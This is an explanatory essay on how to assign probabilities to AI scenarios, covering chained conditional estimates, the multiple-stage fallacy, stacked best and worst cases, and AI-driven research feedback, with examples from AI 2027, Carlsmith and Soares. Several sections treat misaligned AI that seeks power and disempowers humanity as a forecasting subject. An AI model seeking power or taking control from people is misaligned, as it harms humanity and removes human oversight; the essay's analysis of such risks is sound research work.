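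The multiplication works the same way for bleak, hopeful and dull stories. One ordinary scenario is that AI improves steadily until 2032, large firms adopt it faster than small ones, unemployment hardly changes, the US Congress passes a modest law on testing, no leading AI company goes bankrupt, and five more unremarkable things happen. If each of these ten developments is 80% likely given the ones before it, this scenario also has an 11% chance. It may feel much more likely because no single step is surprising.

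Suppose a reader gives one detailed bleak story a 1% chance and one detailed hopeful story another 1%. The remaining 98% is spread across every other future, of which the ordinary story is only one, and many of the others are also bleak or hopeful. Proving both extreme stories impossible would raise the ordinary story's probability only from 10.7% to 11.0%. The ordinary story could still be the most likely of the three if its steps are more likely than theirs, but its author has to argue for those steps directly.

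### Stories and outcome classes

An outcome class contains all the stories that share an outcome. Suppose there are forty different stories in which AI progress stalls. Chips run short in one, investors lose patience in another, and researchers run out of useful training data in a third. If each story has a 0.5% chance and no two can both happen, the chance of a stall is 40 × 0.5% = 20%. Someone who saw only one of these stories would be right to think it improbable, but wrong to think a stall equally improbable.

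Suppose forty equally likely stories together give a 20% chance of a stall. Ruling out one of them lowers that chance only to 19.6%, but disproving an assumption that thirty of them share would lower it to about 6%.

Adding the stories' probabilities gives the right total only if no two stories can happen together. If a chip shortage and an investor panic could happen in the same future, the sum counts that future twice. Having more stories also doesn't imply a higher total probability, because an author can split one story into forty by changing the month in which the panic starts. Each version is less likely than the original, and the total stays the same.

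AI 2027 contains a good example of an unlikely detail within a larger class of outcomes. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the most important points, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, but then had to fill in details that it knew were unlikely. One was what exactly the misaligned AI wants. The team wrote out several hypotheses and chose the one in which the AI comes to value things that help with almost any goal, such as influence, for their own sake. Lifland recalled that the team gave this hypothesis "maybe 10% or 20%".

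That single detail means the race ending, exactly as written, has a probability of at most 20%. But the objection that AI would probably want something else is a weak argument against an AI takeover, since systems with quite different goals could also seek power. Lifland calls this a trade-off, because a vague claim is more likely to be true but a specific one gives other people something to examine.

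### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Multiplying probabilities can also produce an estimate for a whole class of outcomes, provided the steps are general enough that most stories in the class include them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six such steps to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones were true. His argument concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power over people would help them carry out those plans.

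Other people have since estimated the probabilities of the same premises. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected estimates from superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Lifland gave his estimates in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

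| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
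| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| All six, multiplied | about 5% | about 0.2% | about 30% |

Lifland gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to four of the six premises, and although none was more than twice Carlsmith's, his total is six times as high. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that developers would have the means and the motive to build dangerous systems, and much less confident that the damage would spread. They also doubted that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith sees less reason to defer to skilled forecasters on that last premise because he regards it as largely a matter of ethics.

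All of these numbers are several years old. Carlsmith wrote in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and in May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. In 2023 he wrote that the superforecasters had made him somewhat more sceptical of his view but had not changed it much. He never considered the original 5% precise. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

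Carlsmith also treats the product as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false. For instance, someone might build the systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), written for an Open Philanthropy contest on the future of AI, uses a longer chain of steps and reaches a much lower estimate. It sets a high bar for "transformative" AGI, which must be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less (under $25 an hour) and be in use on a large scale. Each step is given a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

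| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
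| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%, while the contest's judges had put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still thought AGI was likely at some point, and Sanders worked at OpenAI. The first five steps alone bring the chance down to about 1%, so even a reader who expected no delay from regulation, war or the other possible interruptions would end up far below the judges.

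The forecast runs until 2043, so nobody can score it yet. AI has improved so much since 2023 that the UK government rewrote all its scenarios, and this progress bears most directly on the first two steps. If someone now considered both steps certain and left the other eight probabilities unchanged, the overall probability would rise only to about 1.7%. This is the right way to update under the chain rule, because the other eight numbers already assume that the first two steps have succeeded. They would need to change only if success came earlier, or more easily, than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had imagined. The main objection to arguments of this kind is that people are bad at imagining that the earlier steps have succeeded.

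### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the reference wiki Arbital, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or no more than 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's 50% for each of the two remaining stages implied a 25% chance.

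A low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, and Trump's success surprised many people. Silver's mistake was more likely in the later stages, where he seems to have pictured the Trump of August 2015 rather than a candidate who had already beaten the odds four times.

This mistake can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a team has to complete ten tasks and is equally likely to be very good or hopeless. A good team succeeds at each task 95% of the time, and a hopeless one 5% of the time. Considered separately, each task has a 50% chance of success, and multiplying ten of those gives about 0.1%. The true chance of completing all ten is about 30%, because the team has a 50% chance of being good and a good team has about a 60% chance of completing them all. After one success, the chance of the next is already about 90%, so using 50% for every task gives an estimate about 300 times too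 low.

Arbital lists other ways to go wrong. Forecasters leave out alternative routes to an outcome. For example, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a fight at the party convention, never took place. People also prefer middling probabilities, because 95% sounds overconfident, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into more stages, and a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to do so.

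Yudkowsky goes too far in advising people never to reason this way. The chain rule is true, and Silver's one bad forecast cannot show that multiplying usually does worse than guessing the total. Online shops routinely multiply the shares of visitors who pass each stage to estimate how many will buy something. But they can measure those shares, and nobody can measure how often misaligned AI disempowers humanity. Some events do require many things to happen, and Carlsmith, who accepts most of the worries about his method, points out that an argument with fewer premises may just depend on conditions that are left unstated.

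Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly about the fallacy. They put the overall probability that all six of Carlsmith's premises are true at 1%, five times the product of their median answers. Yudkowsky would predict a difference in that direction, but this is a small and imperfect test, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' own products. The wording of the question also matters. On a separate question in the same project, the group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070.

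Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they invite readers to substitute their own numbers. They predict that few will get above 10%, which would require an average of about 80% per step. They respond that they kept the steps generic, so that many routes to AGI would pass through them, and that they conditioned on the earlier steps. In a world on course for transformative AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today. They also expect higher risks of regulation, war and engineered pandemics, so conditioning lowers some of their numbers.

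This did not satisfy one commenter, whom Sanders addresses as Paul, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. Paul compared the method to a mistake about sums. If five independent quantities each follow a bell curve, each has an even chance of being above its average, and so does their total. Someone who required all five to be above average would put the chance at 1 in 32. Likewise, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and very capable AI could manage with mediocre robots.

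Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities. This does not answer the point about sums, because conditioning gives the correct probability that all five quantities are above average, and the total can be high even when some are not. As Paul acknowledged, part of the criticism does not apply to the forecast, because the step on running costs already weighs possible software needs against possible hardware progress. Sanders had a stronger reply about wars. His 70% is the chance that no war delays transformative AGI beyond 2043, so it allows for wars that do not cause such a delay. Paul still thought it odd to list events that might slow AI down without also listing things that might speed it up.

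### Does safety or disaster need everything to go right?

In Carlsmith's argument, a disaster requires six things to happen, so people avoid it if any one of them fails. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues the reverse in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). By "disjunctive" he means that any one of many routes is enough for disaster, while survival needs many things to go right. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

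He lists many conditions. At least one leading organisation has to have enough time to build AGI and make it safe, without any government interfering. Safety researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of this work before they have an AGI to study. The organisation's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and nobody may leak the technology.

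Soares had warned of the multiple-stage fallacy, and he admits that his list invites the same complaint. He doesn't multiply the probabilities of solving each problem, because they are correlated. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others. However many problems he adds, he says, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. In the example of the ten tasks, this is the chance that the team is good. Soares thinks this chance is low, and cites the US government's ban on private COVID testing early in the pandemic.

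A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares's list takes for granted that an early rogue AI could defeat humanity, which has to be true for disaster to be the default. An argument that disaster has many routes can therefore also depend on several things all being true.

A long list of ways something could happen can also make it look too likely, as the title *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Suppose someone names ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty routes it is 88%. If the true figure for each is 2%, ten routes give only 18%. Adding a few percentage points to each route can look cautious and still make disaster seem nearly certain, just as cautious estimates for each stage can make an event seem nearly impossible.

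Both descriptions are logically possible because the opposite of "all of these things happen" is "at least one of them does not". Carlsmith's appendix uses this to restate his argument as a case for optimism. The shortest version gives a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build the systems by 2070. If somebody can, it gives a 65% chance that safe ones will not be much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder, it gives an 80% chance that the systems will still not disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. Any one of these outcomes is enough to avoid this catastrophe, so the chance of avoiding it is 1 − 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20, or about 95%.

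Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, also treat survival as the outcome with several routes. Their argument for doom has two premises, that AI becomes extremely powerful and that, if it does, it destroys humanity. Each survival story is a way to avoid that outcome. Having several routes is not very reassuring, though, if each is unlikely to work. With four routes, each with a 50% chance of working after the others had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6%. If each had only a 20% chance, it would be about 41%.

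Carlsmith and Soares, however, would still disagree if they used the same wording. The outcomes they describe are similar enough that Carlsmith's 5%, or even somewhat more than 10%, plainly conflicts with Soares's more than 90%. They disagree partly about how people would respond to a frightening failure. Carlsmith thinks product recalls, new laws and international agreements could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe, though he describes several ways they might fail. Soares calls it wishful thinking to expect a warning to make people take the danger seriously, given how governments handled the pandemic.

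But people who seem to disagree are sometimes estimating different things. The event that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast requires all ten steps to succeed, partly because it has a deadline. A war that delayed AGI until 2050 would prevent that event without making AGI any less likely in the long run. If there were no deadline, several of the steps would no longer be necessary.

The choice of target matters in the same way for safety. In his review, Lifland compares the problem to a strategy board game, where players aim for positions they can probably win from. He would ask how likely people are to reach a stable state in which nobody will ever deploy an AI that disempowers humanity. He thinks Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to picture one system trying to take over and to forget how many developers would have to behave safely. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters,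 but objected to a broader version of Lifland's target, in which humanity also fulfils its potential, because people could miss it by misusing obedient AI, suffering a disaster unrelated to AI, or ending up with a merely mediocre future.

Success in that broad sense and catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense are not the only possible outcomes, so both can be improbable. Someone could give each a 10% chance without contradiction. The other 80% would go to futures that are neither, including ones where developers have not built such systems by 2070 and ones where they have built them and people keep control but use it badly.

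## What happens when every assumption is set to good or to bad

A scenario with hardly any details can still be very unlikely if its author assumes that every important factor turns out well, or that every one turns out badly. Middling scenarios mostly avoid this problem because their good and bad assumptions partly cancel out. How unlikely a best or worst case is depends largely on whether the factors tend to move together.

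Suppose a country's experience of AI depends on five factors: how useful the systems are, how safe they are, how widely people benefit, how well workers adjust and how well governments cooperate. Each factor has a score, where higher is better, and the outcome is the sum of the scores. Each score follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. An optimist sets every factor at its own 90th percentile, a value it has a 10% chance of exceeding. The result is usually much more extreme than a 90th-percentile future, even though each assumption seems restrained.

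### The arithmetic of five good assumptions

The combined outcome lies at the percentile

Φ(1.28n / √(n + n(n−1)ρ))

Here n is the number of factors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them. The correlation is 1 if they always move together, 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be low when the other is high. The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above its average. Φ, the normal cumulative distribution, converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile.

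The top of the fraction is the optimist's total, n factors each 1.28 above average. The bottom is the standard deviation of the sum, the square root of its variance. Each factor adds 1 to that variance, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of factors adds ρ. When the factors are unrelated, low values of some usually offset high values of others, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n, while the optimist's total grows in proportion to n.

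| Correlation (ρ), five factors | Percentile of the combined outcome | Chance of an outcome at least this good | Where to set each factor for a true 90th-percentile outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 99.99 | 1 in 9,300 | 67th percentile |
| 0 | 99.8 | 1 in 480 | 72nd |
| 0.2 | 98.4 | 1 in 61 | 78th |
| 0.5 | 95 | 1 in 20 | 84th |
| 1 | 90 | 1 in 10 | 90th |

The same figures apply to a pessimist who sets every factor at its 10th percentile. Together, the five cautious-looking assumptions describe a 1-in-480 future if the factors are unrelated, and a 1-in-20 future if their correlation is 0.5. A prudent government would plan for a 1-in-20 future. Two people could therefore agree on the range of every factor and still disagree about whether the worst case deserves attention, because they disagree about the correlation ρ between the factors.

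If the five factors are unrelated, the chance that all of them reach their 90th percentiles at once is 1 in 100,000. An equally good total is more likely than that, because other combinations of the factors can also produce it.

Adding factors makes the extremes less likely, but correlation between the factors limits the effect. With ten unrelated factors, the combined outcome has a 1-in-40,000 chance. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 24, and it never falls below about 1 in 29, however many factors there are. The formula also works when factors multiply instead of adding, provided their logarithms follow bell curves, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

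### Population, pensions and polluted soil

Demographers have published high and low variants alongside their main projections for decades. In the high variant of the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), women in every country have half a child more than in the medium projection from 2034 onwards, after smaller increases in the first ten years. In the low variant, they have half a child fewer. A country with 2.1 births per woman in the medium projection therefore has 2.6 in the high variant and 1.6 in the low variant. Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014) point out that such variants have no probabilistic interpretation.

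A difference of half a child per woman may be a modest surprise for one country, and the variants are too narrow for countries where women average three or more children. But the high variant for the world requires the same surprise everywhere at once. Suppose the world had 200 countries of equal size, and half a child extra were the 90th percentile in each. The chance of the world total being as high as the variant would be about 1 in 27,000 if the correlation between countries were 0.1, and about 1 in 28 if it were 0.5.

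The UN's probabilistic projections address this through simulation. For each country, the Population Division computes 2,000 possible paths of fertility, life expectancy and migration, then adds the countries together path by path, so that high fertility in one can offset low fertility in another. It also makes unexpected changes in fertility more similar in countries that border each other, lie in the same region or had the same colonial ruler after 1945. The high and low variants have a separate weakness, because they hold mortality and migration at their medium values. Lutz and Goldstein list the frequent focus on fertility alone as one drawback of variants. Leaving out uncertainty about mortality and migration can make a range too narrow, even when assuming high or low fertility in every country at once makes it too wide.

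Statistics Norway's official projections also combine high fertility, high life expectancy and high immigration in one variant and the three low values in another. Keilman (2023), in *Can We Rely on Projections of the Immigrant Population?*, simulated the country's population 3,000 times, using the official medium projection as his central path. For 2060, the official variants run from 5.18 to 7.09 million people, while 80% of his simulations lie between 5.50 and 6.77 million. The official range is about 50% wider, which is about the width of a 95% interval if his results roughly follow a bell curve. The extra width doesn't make the official range wrong, but readers can't tell from the variants whether they cover 80% of the possibilities or 95%.

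The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* compares two ways of projecting the finances of the main US public pension and disability programme. The first uses a high-cost case, in which the demographic, economic and programme assumptions are all set to values that raise the programme's cost as a share of taxable pay, and a low-cost case, in which they are all set to values that lower it. The second uses 5,000 simulations in which fertility, death rates, immigration, wages, unemployment and other variables fluctuate largely independently, so their effects often offset one another. On four of the six measures compared, the range containing 95% of the simulations lies inside the range between the low-cost and high-cost cases. One of the four is the year the programme's reserves run out, which is between 2032 and 2039 in 95% of the simulations.

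On the other two measures, the simulated range extends beyond the stacked one at one or both ends. Stacking doesn't guarantee an extreme result, partly because a value that is bad in one respect can be good in another. For example, the Trustees' high-cost case assumes low interest rates, which hurt a fund that has savings. Once the savings are gone, low rates slow the growth of the accumulated shortfall, so they make the case milder on the measure that compares this shortfall with annual costs. Setting every AI factor to "bad" raises the same problem. Slow progress, for instance, is bad for medicine but may be good for people whose jobs AI would otherwise take.

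A scenario can also be implausible because it assumes an extreme outcome every year. The Trustees note that if costs have a 2.5% chance of exceeding some level in any given year, the chance that they average more than that over many years is well below 2.5%, because bad years usually alternate with better ones. An AI scenario in which progress is unusually fast every year is very unlikely for the same reason, unless one fast year makes the next more likely to be fast.

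However, the simulations give a narrow range partly because the Trustees let most variables vary independently. The Trustees warn that the results are sensitive to this assumption and that the true uncertainty may be larger. Population forecasts have shown how much can change when several countries surprise forecasters in the same direction. The summary volume of the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% ten years earlier, after fertility fell faster than expected in some of the most populous countries.

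Environmental regulators call this problem compounded conservatism. To estimate the risk from polluted soil, an assessor might multiply the concentration of a chemical, the amount of soil a child swallows, the years of exposure and the potency of the chemical, choosing a cautious value for each. Suppose the four quantities are independent, their logarithms follow bell curves, and each has a 95th percentile three times its median. Multiplying the four 95th percentiles gives a risk 81 times the median. The true 95th percentile of the risk is only nine times the median, and the assessor's figure is at about the 99.95th percentile. Such an estimate is useful for screening, because if even that risk is too small to matter, nobody needs to investigate further, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on a clean-up.

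### Do the AI factors move together?

Demographers and actuaries can estimate correlations from decades of records. There are no past AI transitions to learn from, so a scenario writer has to judge how closely the factors are linked by reasoning about their causes.

Money can push several assumptions in the same direction. Investment pays for the computing power that companies use to train models, run experiments and serve customers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that make the next models more capable. They write that this is self-evidently happening already at the level of a single company. The loop ties capability, adoption and investment together, whether they are rising or falling. A collapse of investor confidence would slow all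 three, which is why the slowdown scenarios in the government and think-tank sets are so internally consistent.

A common cause of this kind mainly makes very fast and very slow futures more likely, but speed doesn't determine whether a future is good or bad. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build itself could bring enormous good in science and healthcare but might also increase the risk of humans losing control. If the factors behind speed are correlated, both very good and very bad futures could therefore become more likely.

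Most bleak scenarios combine fast progress with poor safeguards, and these fit together because fast progress leaves less time to build safeguards. The UK government's Take-Off scenario, for example, has extreme scores on four of its six axes, but a single arms race explains the low cooperation, the low security and part of the speed. The most ambitious hopeful scenarios combine fast progress with good safeguards, which tend to conflict. Amodei avoids the conflict by assuming that AI can be reliably controlled. On this reasoning, the bleak extreme is more likely than a count of its assumptions suggests, and the hopeful extreme is less likely. Fast progress would conflict less with good safeguards if AI did much of the safety research, as it does in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 and the later years of Plan A.

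Other forces also make extreme outcomes less likely. Besides scarce computing power, which limits experiments, Cunningham and colleagues mention that economic growth may be too slow to support ever larger investments. They also describe political resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Faster building provokes more opposition, so the factors behind a very fast future become negatively correlated, and the first row of the table shows how much even a weak negative correlation matters. But political reactions can also speed up development, as in AI 2027, where officials move faster because they fear China.

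### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect the factors to move together is that AI can help improve AI. Whether this feedback dies away or continues depends on its strength, which Cunningham and colleagues measure with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI discovers better algorithms faster. The strength of that loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Better algorithms can also directly make the next improvement harder or easier to find, and this effect counts toward the loop's strength too.

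When outside inputs such as human researchers and computing power stop increasing, growth slows down if the total is below 1 and continues at a constant rate if it is exactly 1. If the total is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Even fully automated research slows down if each discovery makes the next one sufficiently harder. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too confident when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

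To see where AI is today, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

1. The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
2. The increase in research effort from a one-point rise in AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this one.
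3. The response of capability to better algorithms. They infer this from the response to computing power, and get about 6.5.

The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

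Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. In early 2025, AI tools gave engineers no clear benefit. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The leading Claude models improved by 16 points over about the same period, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback was probably even weaker, but they also think it is getting stronger.

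The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is therefore reasonable, but it depends on uncertain inputs. One cited estimate has algorithms improving tenfold each year instead of threefold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, below the reported 9%. A productivity gain of twofold rather than fourfold would give only about 4% per point, below either threshold. Two of the same researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The calculation also leaves out the slower loop through revenue and investment, which would add to the total.

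Feedback below the threshold still widens the range of futures. At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.6. Each gain then leads to another 0.6 times as large, and together they add up to about 2.5 times the original gain. At a strength of 0.8 the total would be five times the original, and at 0.9 it would be ten times. So a small disagreement about how fast computing power will grow can become a large disagreement about AI, and a small disagreement about the feedback itself can matter even more.

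The feedback could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that part's computing needs to zero, efficiency would only double. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit and leave the higher apples to people. Cunningham's larger group also distinguishes narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones that the economy needs. AI could speed up the part of research that computers can easily check, but not become much better at running a hospital. Very fast AI research would then be less closely linked to rapid economic change than many scenarios assume.

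Forecasters considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely when METR asked them in August 2025. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The survey came before most of the evidence of stronger feedback that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

### When the middle is thin

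Some people expect AI either to stall or to take off, with little chance of anything in between. Their probability distribution over outcomes would have two peaks. Correlation alone cannot produce this shape in the five-factor example if the factors jointly follow a normal distribution, because their sum then has a single peak in the middle however high ρ is. Raising ρ only widens the curve.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement using a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. It compares the strength of the feedback from AI progress to further AI progress with how quickly further progress becomes harder. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. More productive researchers can speed up progress without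 pushing the number above 1, so rapid progress alone doesn't prove that a take-off is happening. Companies that share improvements can together exceed the threshold even if none would alone, and rising difficulty can later bring the number back below 1.

But a threshold can still produce a distribution with only one peak. Suppose the first round of AI research adds one unit of progress, and each later round adds R times as much as the one before. After ten rounds, the total is about 2.5 units if R is 0.6, 10 units if R is 1, and 70 units if R is 1.4. If R is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4, half of all futures end with between 2.5 and 10 units, and the other half are spread increasingly thinly between 10 and 70. This distribution has one peak, near the low end, and a long tail above it.

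A limit that rules out the most extreme futures can create a second peak, because it stops the fast futures at about the same level. If chips and electricity can support no more than 20 units, nearly a third of all futures end at that limit. Half still end below 10, and only about 18% end between 10 and 20.

The gap takes time to appear. After three rounds, the totals in the same example range from about 2 to 4.4 units, and none is near the ceiling. There could therefore be many middling futures for 2030, even if the same uncertainty about feedback leaves few by 2040.

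## Why a scenario is not a central forecast

To avoid stacking good or bad assumptions, a writer could choose the most likely development at each step. The resulting story sounds like a central forecast, but it usually contains too few surprises and moves too fast. Even if its date is sensible, the writer's own median estimate may be years later. This gap can cause a lot of confusion. AI 2027 names a single year in its title, but by the time it came out, all of its authors had later medians.

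### The most likely history has no surprises

In Lifland's example, an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, which makes the chance of at least one within five years 84%. A writer who picks the likelier outcome for each month will still produce a five-year scenario with no extraordinary events.

The writer has judged each month correctly, and sixty quiet months is the most likely single history, with a 16% chance. A history with one event in a specified month and none in the other 59 has a chance of only 0.03 × 0.97⁵⁹, or about 0.5%. But there are sixty such histories, one for each month, and together they have a 30% chance.

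| Extraordinary events in five years | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| One | 30% |
| Two | 27% |
| Three | 16% |
| Four or more | 11% |

The most likely number of events is one, and the average is 1.8. A writer therefore does better to decide how many surprises to expect before choosing which ones to include. The choice of event and month will be nearly arbitrary, and a critic can fairly call it unlikely, but the whole story will resemble the real future more closely.

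The "most likely" outcome also depends on how the writer groups the possibilities. Suppose an advanced AI has a 30% chance of having the goal its developers intended, and a 70% chance of having one of ten other goals, each equally likely. A writer who compares all eleven goals will choose the intended one, because each of the others has only a 7% chance. A writer who first asks whether the AI is misaligned will decide that it is, and then pick one of the other ten.

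Lifland told AXRP that his team settled the big questions before the details. That order is sensible because the big questions affect the ending most. But writers have to decide which questions are big, so two writers with identical beliefs could still produce different stories.

### Five steps in a row

Timing causes a similar problem. Suppose five steps have to happen one after another before AI can do some important job. The length of each step follows a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve), with a median of one year and a standard deviation of the logarithm, σ, of 1. About two-thirds of the time, a step takes between four and a half months and 2.7 years.

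This distribution is lopsided because a step can overrun by many years but can never take less than no time. Its mode, median and average are therefore different:

- The mode is e^(−σ²), or 0.37 years.
- The median is 1 year.
- The average is e^(σ²/2), or 1.65 years.

Over five unrelated steps, the differences become large.

| Five steps in a row | Years |
|---|---|
| Every step takes its most likely time | 1.8 |
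| Every step takes its median time | 5 |
| Most likely total | about 5 |
| Median total | about 7 |
| Average total | 8.2 |

A scenario in which each of five steps takes its most likely time finishes in 1.8 years, but the chance of finishing that quickly is well below 1%. A step can finish a few months early at most, but it can run years late, so over five steps the delays usually outweigh the time saved. Builders underestimate the total in the same way when they add up the normal time for each job and allow nothing for bad weather or a late delivery.

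The size of the error depends on whether the steps' durations are related. If a common cause made all five steps equally fast or slow, the total would always be five times the length of one step. The most likely total would then be 1.8 years, as in the story, but the median would be five years.

Some readers suspected AI 2027 of this error because its authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The criticism applies more to its events than to its date. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, so the date matched a judgement about the whole period. The modal year in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is also a judgement about the milestone itself, not a sum of the most likely steps.

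### How the story came to be set in 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2024, when the group began its first draft. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about the gaps between good benchmark scores and real work. The story was still set in 2027 when the group published it in April.

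Scott Alexander explained the choice that month in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and that it would have been annoying to change. The other team members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning the team saw roughly a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

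Lifland told AXRP that moving events to 2028 or 2029, or making the take-off twice as fast or slow, would have meant rewriting much of the text. Because a month-by-month story is much harder to revise than a median forecast, it tends to keep the date its authors believed when they began.

The medians kept changing after publication. In the table below, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone, at which a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than the world's best human team working without AI.

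| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

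The April 2026 dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both AGI medians about a year and a half earlier after AI coding improved faster than the group expected. Both men had made larger changes before. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, and Kokotajlo's moved from around 2050 in early 2020 to about 2030 later that year.

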